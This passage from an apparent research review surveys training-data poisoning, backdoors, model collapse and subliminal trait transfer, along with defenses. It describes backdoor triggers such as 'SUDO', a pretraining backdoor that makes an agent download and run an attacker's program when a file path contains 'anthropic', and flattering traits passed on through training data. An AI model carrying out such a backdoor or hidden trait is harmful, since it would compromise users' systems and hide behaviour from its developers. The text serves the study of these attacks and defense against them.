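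Zhang and colleagues' data shows this difference among deliberate tools. A blogger's homemade maze served a small pool of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. Nepenthes and a service called Poison Fountain generate new text instead, so duplicate removal would delete only 16 of their 525 captures.

Removing duplicates also leaves one copy behind. This may still stop a backdoor, since 250 identical planted documents would shrink to one, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to create one. It helps less against an accidental error that exists in only a few copies, such as the misread journal articles.

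### Fluent text with wrong content

The simplest quality filters are rules that discard documents with too many symbols, too few letters or a lot of repetition. Others are classifiers trained to recognize text that developers consider good, such as educational pages. Both work well on spam and broken pages because these often look bad. Poison Fountain gives crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors, so it is a better test of whether the filters detect false content.

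Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses and had three people check 322 of them. They found errors in 68%, including invented facts, faulty logic and calls to functions that don't exist. One sports report described a game involving a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros. The researchers then ran the text through reproductions of three public pipelines.

| Text | Passes FineWeb | Passes C4 | Passes DCLM |
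|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

Poison Fountain text passed the C4 and FineWeb pipelines more often than ordinary web pages did, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English. If no non-English pages passed, about 54% of the English pages passed C4 and 31% passed FineWeb. On that assumption, C4 passed the planted text about as often as genuine English pages, and FineWeb passed it less than half as often.

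Most of the rejections came from one formatting rule, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often, so FineWeb's stricter result doesn't mean that it detected the errors. A developer who relied on that rule would lose nearly all of the genuine documentation and still keep 13% of the planted text.

The filters were no better with code. StarCoder2, a pipeline for programming data, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the planted code that people had checked, 66.5% was faulty before filtering and 65.2% afterward. An honest programmer's faulty code would presumably pass too, if it looked normal.

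DCLM rejected almost all of the planted text, but not because of its quality classifier. On its own, the classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Most of the planted text is written like technical documentation, which may be why quality classifiers score it highly.

Zhang and colleagues also ran quality filters on poisoned examples from three published attacks, including Rando and Tramèr's preference data with the trigger "SUDO", and on clean versions of the same examples. The filters accepted poisoned and clean examples at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, so they gave almost no protection against these attacks, which were known to work.

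Checking whether the text is true would address both accidental and planted errors. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a pipeline that scores documents on factual accuracy, grammar, depth and other qualities, and keeps only those with high overall scores. However, such automatic judgments can be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same definitions of an error that their human checkers had used. The models' agreement with the humans was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. A score that combines accuracy with fluency could also let good writing make up for false claims.

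### Toxicity filters and leftover tokens

Toxicity filters use lists of blocked websites, classifiers or both to remove material such as pornography and hate speech. Whether they catch a planted document depends on its subject. A classifier would probably flag replies to dangerous requests, but it would not flag a false claim about a car brand or a faulty piece of code. Nobody seems to have measured how much planted pretraining text these filters remove.

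Blocking a website doesn't require judging its text, so it can stop both a spam site and a propaganda site that somebody has already identified. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reported finding content in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that influencing language models is one of the network's aims, though a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't prove that it passed anyone's filters. A developer can block the network's known addresses, but that wouldn't stop the same claims in comments on respectable sites.

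Unwanted web text can cause problems even if a model hardly trains on it. Before training, a program called a tokenizer scans a sample of text and turns common strings of characters into single tokens. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the training text, the model has a token whose meaning it never learned. Such tokens are called under-trained, and those that make a model misbehave are called glitch tokens.

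The best-known glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. The usual explanation is that the name appeared constantly in a forum where users counted upward together, and that this forum was in the tokenizer's sample but mostly missing from the training data. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), glitch tokens can make a model repeat itself, write nonsense or give an unrelated answer, and they sometimes get past content filters. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4o's vocabulary contained phrases from Chinese scam, pornography and gambling sites.

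A glitch token behaves much like an accidental backdoor trigger. Filtering can create one if a developer removes spam from the training text but not from the tokenizer's sample. Such under-trained tokens often have unusual internal representations, so a developer can look for them without knowing which strings are affected. That check would probably miss a planted trigger made of ordinary words, because the model has learned those tokens normally.

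### How many planted documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out how much poison an attacker needs. Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

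The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the data, so a developer who doubles the amount of web text can't count on the extra text to dilute poison that filters miss. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether filters would remove the documents or whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

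An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), found that three of four attacks persisted through later training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. For simple attacks that make a model useless when the trigger appears in its input, 0.001% was enough.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested a more dangerous behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to train the models to carry out requests by writing computer commands. The poison was meant to make the models respond to a file path containing the word "anthropic" by writing a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

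| Model size | At least one of 32 samples had the command | A single sample had the command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

News reports featured the 92.7% figure, which counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed model may receive the trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to work only once. The last column is the relevant measure for one user making one request.

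If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, the two measures would be related by

$$P_{32} = 1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

With $p = 0.509$, at least one of 32 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate was lower, 92.7%, because some requests never produced the command. The difference is larger for a second trigger, a rare string of symbols inserted into an unrelated request. It worked in 1.8% of single samples. If the chance were always the same, that would give 44% over 32 attempts, but the measured rate was 10.5%. A few requests or training runs must account for most of the successes.

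Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%. The poisoned models also never produced the attacker's command when given a standard set of 300 requests without the trigger.

In Hu and colleagues' study, a poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests, and they trained just one model at that rate. So the study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for this kind of attack. Teaching a model to write gibberish seems to take far fewer poisoned documents than teaching it a harmful action that survives later training.

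Hu and colleagues added the planted documents to text that had already passed FineWeb's filters, so the experiment shows what happens after poison gets through, not how much would get through. The documents looked like ordinary technical writing, and they expect filters to have trouble catching them.

### Planted opinions fade more easily

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments, using false or one-sided claims instead of a trigger. The comments favored one name over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favored name in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, lowering the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%.

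Larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning, but they kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that later training affects opinions about Boeing but contains nothing about the backdoor's trigger. The two studies also used different training data, model sizes and measures, so this explanation is a guess.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose, and this can remove planted text too. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and a trigger for harmful replies in 6.7%, but false claims about companies survived in 65.3%. Rewriting should also clean up menus and broken formatting, but it is less likely to correct an accidental false statement, because a good paraphrase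 keeps the meaning.

### Checking medical claims against known facts

If filters can't tell which documents are true, a developer can check the finished model's answers instead. Alber, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), after planting medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training dataset. Replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to give harmful medical answers, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

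The check uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A program breaks a model's answer into claims of the same form and flags any claim without a match in the graph as possible misinformation.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about 80% of its flags were correct. It doesn't depend on why the model is wrong, so it should also catch a false claim the model learned from an outdated or careless web page. Alber and colleagues tested it on models with planted misinformation, so their results don't show how well it works on accidental errors.

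A knowledge graph has gaps, so the program may flag a true claim about a new treatment because nobody has added it to the graph yet. The method also works only for subjects where experts have built such a graph. No such graph covers whether Boeing makes better planes than Airbus, and a medical graph would not help detect a command that downloads a malicious program.

### Clean text can change what poison does

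Web filters mostly judge each document alone, but a document's effect can depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction saying that only passing the grading script mattered. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before. When clean examples without the instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

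Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn which part of the input goes with the bad behavior. If every example has both the task and the instruction, the model can associate the behavior with the task. Adding examples of the same sort of task without the instruction or the behavior makes the instruction the better predictor. The researchers found similar effects in other small experiments, including one with mislabeled handwritten digits, so accidental errors might combine with clean data in the same way. They didn't test pretraining on web text.

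A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. A more realistic test would put planted documents and known scraping errors through the same complete pipeline, then train one model on what survives and another on clean text. Graf and colleagues measured filtering and training in separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured only filtering, and Hu and colleagues measured only training. None of the three studies included accidental errors such as the misread columns.

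## Machine-generated text in the training data

A collection of machine-generated text can harm a model trained on it even when every document is correct and well written, whereas a misread column or a planted claim is a fault in a particular document. The text may lack the variety of human writing, so models gradually lose whatever is rare. It may also pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even though nobody can find that trait in any of the documents.

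### Fitting a curve to its own output

Suppose adult heights in a town average 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Someone measures ten people and fits a bell curve to their heights. They then draw ten invented heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and keep repeating the drawing and fitting. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the fitted curve (the geometric mean over many runs of this experiment).

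| Rounds of fitting | Ten heights per round | 100 heights per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real town) | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 5.6 cm | 9.5 cm |
| 20 | 3.2 cm | 9.0 cm |
| 50 | 0.6 cm | 7.8 cm |
| 100 | 0.03 cm | 6.0 cm |

The variance shrinks because errors in successive rounds multiply, even though the usual estimate of the variance is correct on average. If the estimate is 50% too low in one round and 50% too high in the next, the result is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. With $n$ heights per round, the logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/(n-1)$ per round on average.

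Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1. They call the general process "model collapse". A model first loses rare cases, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

Text loses rare cases in the same way. A phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000 sentences. If the phrase is missing and the next model learns only from that sample, the model cannot recover it.

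Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. They measured the damage by perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. It was 20 to 28 points higher for models trained without any of the original articles, but only slightly higher when the researchers kept a random 10% of the originals in each round.

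### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation discarded all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that data accumulates, since new web pages don't replace the old ones. When models were trained on the original data plus everything generated since, their errors no longer grew without limit.

The heights show why. Suppose each round adds $n$ invented heights to the existing ones, and we fit the curve to all of them. The batch added in round $g$ is only $1/g$ of the data, so its random error moves the average by only $1/g$ as much. If the curve's standard deviation stays at $\sigma$ and the real heights count as the first batch, the variance of the estimated average after $G$ batches is

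$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{g^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

When each batch replaces the last, the variance of the estimated average after $G$ batches is $G\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original heights and $n$ is the number of heights per batch. With 100 heights per batch, the typical error is 1 cm at first. After 100 batches it is about 10 cm with replacement, but with accumulation it never exceeds about 1.3 cm. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after the limit on the variance under accumulation, which is π²/6 times its initial value.

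Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a less reassuring result in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number, and found that as little as 1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For example, suppose 1% of the heights come from a curve whose average is 5 cm too high. The overall average is then 0.05 cm too high, however many heights we collect. At 40,000 heights, the random error is also about 0.05 cm, and beyond that more data barely helps.

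These results are compatible because they use different definitions of collapse. Accumulation keeps the error below a limit. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether the error keeps falling toward zero, which it may not do even if it stays below that limit.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that models collapse when generated data completely replaces real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) both describe collapse in this case as inevitable. The review recommends accumulating data and keeping a high enough share of it real. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of human data the standard remedy and cites evidence that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than using many.

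Researchers haven't settled how much generated text a training mixture can safely contain. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a harmful share as low as 0.1%. The web passed that level long ago, and language models have kept improving. This suggests that any harm has been small compared with the gains from other advances. It doesn't rule out harm, because developers also filter their data and have changed much else in the meantime.

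### How much of the web is machine-generated

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used only English pages from the same archive. The company Graphite counted new articles, and Axios reported the count in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

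| Source | What it counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Axios, citing Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half, mostly AI-written |

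The two figures for English pages differ by a factor of three, although both studies used the Open Pangram detector. The Pew study reports the uncorrected share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for false alarms and missed pages. The Pew study also seems to have used a stricter cutoff. It flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when almost nobody published AI text, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022.

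In its simplest form, the correction works as follows. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the generated ones and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the human ones, the true share is

$$\theta = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They measured false alarms on pages archived before 2022, which come from the same web but contain almost no generated text. A developer can use such pages as a large trusted set just for measuring false alarms.

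The correction gives a good estimate for the whole collection, but it doesn't identify which pages were generated. Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully generated English text in tests on material it hadn't trained on. At that rate, deleting every flagged English-only page would reduce the generated share from 33% to about 12%, still far above the 1% in the theory. On pages that mix English with another language, the false alarm rate was 28.5%, so roughly 60% of those flagged would be human writing.

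Better detectors exist. A commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. It caught 71% of the generated non-English test texts, compared with 36% for the open version. But it is priced by the word, which gets expensive for billions of pages.

### Why scoring single examples makes things worse

Most detectors of bad data look for examples that are mislabeled, unusual or hard to fit. Generated text is usually none of these, since a language model tends to produce probable text. Suppose half of a dataset is real heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the other half is generated heights with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A detector that uses self-influence ranks these heights by their distance from the average. If we delete everything more than 20 cm away, we remove 4.6% of the real heights and 0.006% of the generated ones, so almost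 all the deleted heights belong to real people who are very short or very tall, and the generated data has few such heights.

*Position* (2026), a position paper on small languages, warns that filters designed to remove AI text may also delete rare but authentic language while leaving synthetic text in place. Communities with little text online would then lose some of the human writing they most need to keep.

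Some checks do work on a whole collection. One is to compare its variety with an older collection's, for example by counting the rare words or distinct phrases in each. Another is to measure how often particular patterns appear. Across half a million pages, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. These increases show that the writing has changed overall, but they don't prove anything about a single page.

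The date of collection is even simpler to use. An archive saved in 2021 can't contain text from a chatbot released in 2022, or anything an attacker planted after it was saved. But it also lacks any news since then, so a developer can't rely on it alone.

Developers can also reduce the amount of generated text by choosing their sources. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 6% of .edu and .gov pages contain generated text, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. They estimate the share at 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones. But the least linked sites include those of dog walkers, rabbit breeders and local clubs, and a developer who drops them also loses much of the web's variety.

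A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices. In one design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as preferred at each step, and the model chooses those words slightly more often than it otherwise would. If a 200-word passage contains 130 preferred words, when chance would give about 100, the odds of a coincidence are below one in 10,000. Watermarks identify text only from developers who use them, and heavy rewriting can remove the pattern. A provenance record states where each document came from and which model wrote it. It doesn't depend on the text, but someone has to keep it honestly from the start.

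### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loves a certain animal.
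2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, the student, and train it on 10,000 of the remaining replies without the instruction.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, wolves appeared in 8.9% of the answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterward. But the figure was only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the default instructions that had been present during training. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a very common method that trains a small addition to the weights and uses less compute, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. For dolphins, it didn't appear at all.

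Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found the same effect with other material, including news summaries and lists of names and minerals. The news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost 100% of the time, but never passed on a preference for giraffes.

### Why the two models usually need the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move toward the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a short derivation. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta$. With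 a squared-error loss, a small training step toward those outputs moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether this is toward the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee does not apply.

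In the experiments, the teacher's trait usually comes from an instruction rather than a change in weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that this instruction acts much like adding one fixed direction to the model's internal representations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Different models use different directions for the same idea, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them. The method also failed for animals such as raccoons and frogs, whose directions didn't change the model's stated preference even when the researchers added them directly.

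Subliminal learning doesn't always require models to share a starting point, and it can be less fragile than the first experiments suggest. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite transfer between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. They also produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it, by training only the part that turns tokens into numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that regularization, which normally limits overfitting, strengthens the effect.

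### The same route for accidents and attacks

Researchers gave these teachers their traits on purpose, but the derivation doesn't depend on how a teacher got its trait. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that a developer uses to write code or solve mathematics problems for training data. The bias could reach the next model even if no example mentions politics. A developer who had used the flattering GPT-4o update to write training data might also have passed on the flattery through examples that contained none. Those examples would be harder to find than mentions of goblins, which OpenAI could search for in its data.

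A dishonest data supplier could use the same route. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested a planted version against 11 defenses that inspect or alter training data, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, and none reliably stopped it.

### What filtering misses and whole-dataset checks find

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict, before training, whether a model would pick up a trait from a dataset. People and language models had already removed anything related to the trait from the datasets. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o both predicted a rate of 0% for every trait. The paper's own method averages the model's internal representations over the dataset, adds that average to an untrained model's representations, and asks that model the test questions.

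| Subject the data should favor | Before training | After training | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method got the direction right in three of four cases but badly underestimated the change for Reagan. The researchers also picked the best result from a range of settings, and they knew which questions to ask. They left finding the responsible examples to later work. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that neither average representations nor average gradients gave a usable sign of a trait that came from an instruction.

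Hu and colleagues didn't need to know the trait. Their method, SALVE, looks for the instruction $s$ that makes the whole dataset most probable:

$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x, s)\right].$$

If the teacher had an instruction, that instruction should give the lowest loss. Trying every possible text is impossible, so SALVE first adjusts a list of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. When the training data were number lists from teachers that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. SALVE also worked on real preference data from which the researchers had selected comparisons that encourage flattery or misalignment. They hadn't altered the comparisons, so the only fault was in which ones they included.

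Another approach compares several datasets from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues train a copy of the student on each dataset and record how its weights change. The skills learned vary from task to task, while the trait should be nearly the same each time. Their method, STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction as $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the matrix that describes how the changes vary. This amounts to dividing each average change by its variance. If three datasets change the trait by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a skill by 2, 4 and 6, the trait gets a weight of 150 and the skill a weight of 1.5.

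Removing this direction eliminated the animal preferences in the tests without harming performance on the tasks. Moving the model far along it made the animal turn up in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer could use the method to discover an unsuspected trait. The method seems well suited to an accidental bias that affects everything a teacher writes. But it relies on the trait always being present, and Egan and colleagues haven't tested it on a backdoor, which an attacker could confine to one dataset or one kind of prompt.

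Madl shows that how well a check works depends heavily on where the trait is stored. In a small network for handwritten digits, comparing the student's first training step with the teacher's change in weights predicted transfer with an AUROC of 0.997. No such test was reliable for the traits in language models. Leaving a company's name out of the training loss didn't help much, because the student's average probability for that name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier level. A tendency to agree with false statements passed to the student at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and four audits failed to detect it.

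No one seems to have tested influence functions on subliminal learning. They may detect little, because thousands of number lists each contribute a little and no small group is responsible. However, Nief and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers traced the effect to a limited set of tokens, the ones where teacher and student would predict different numbers. Excluding those tokens from training stopped the transfer, but finding them requires access to the teacher.

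For traits that no audit catches, Madl recommends controlling the teacher and recording where training data comes from. A developer with such records can avoid training a student on output from a model with the same starting weights, or can test the teacher directly for bias. This works against accidental corruption as long as the records are complete, but a dishonest supplier can name the wrong teacher.
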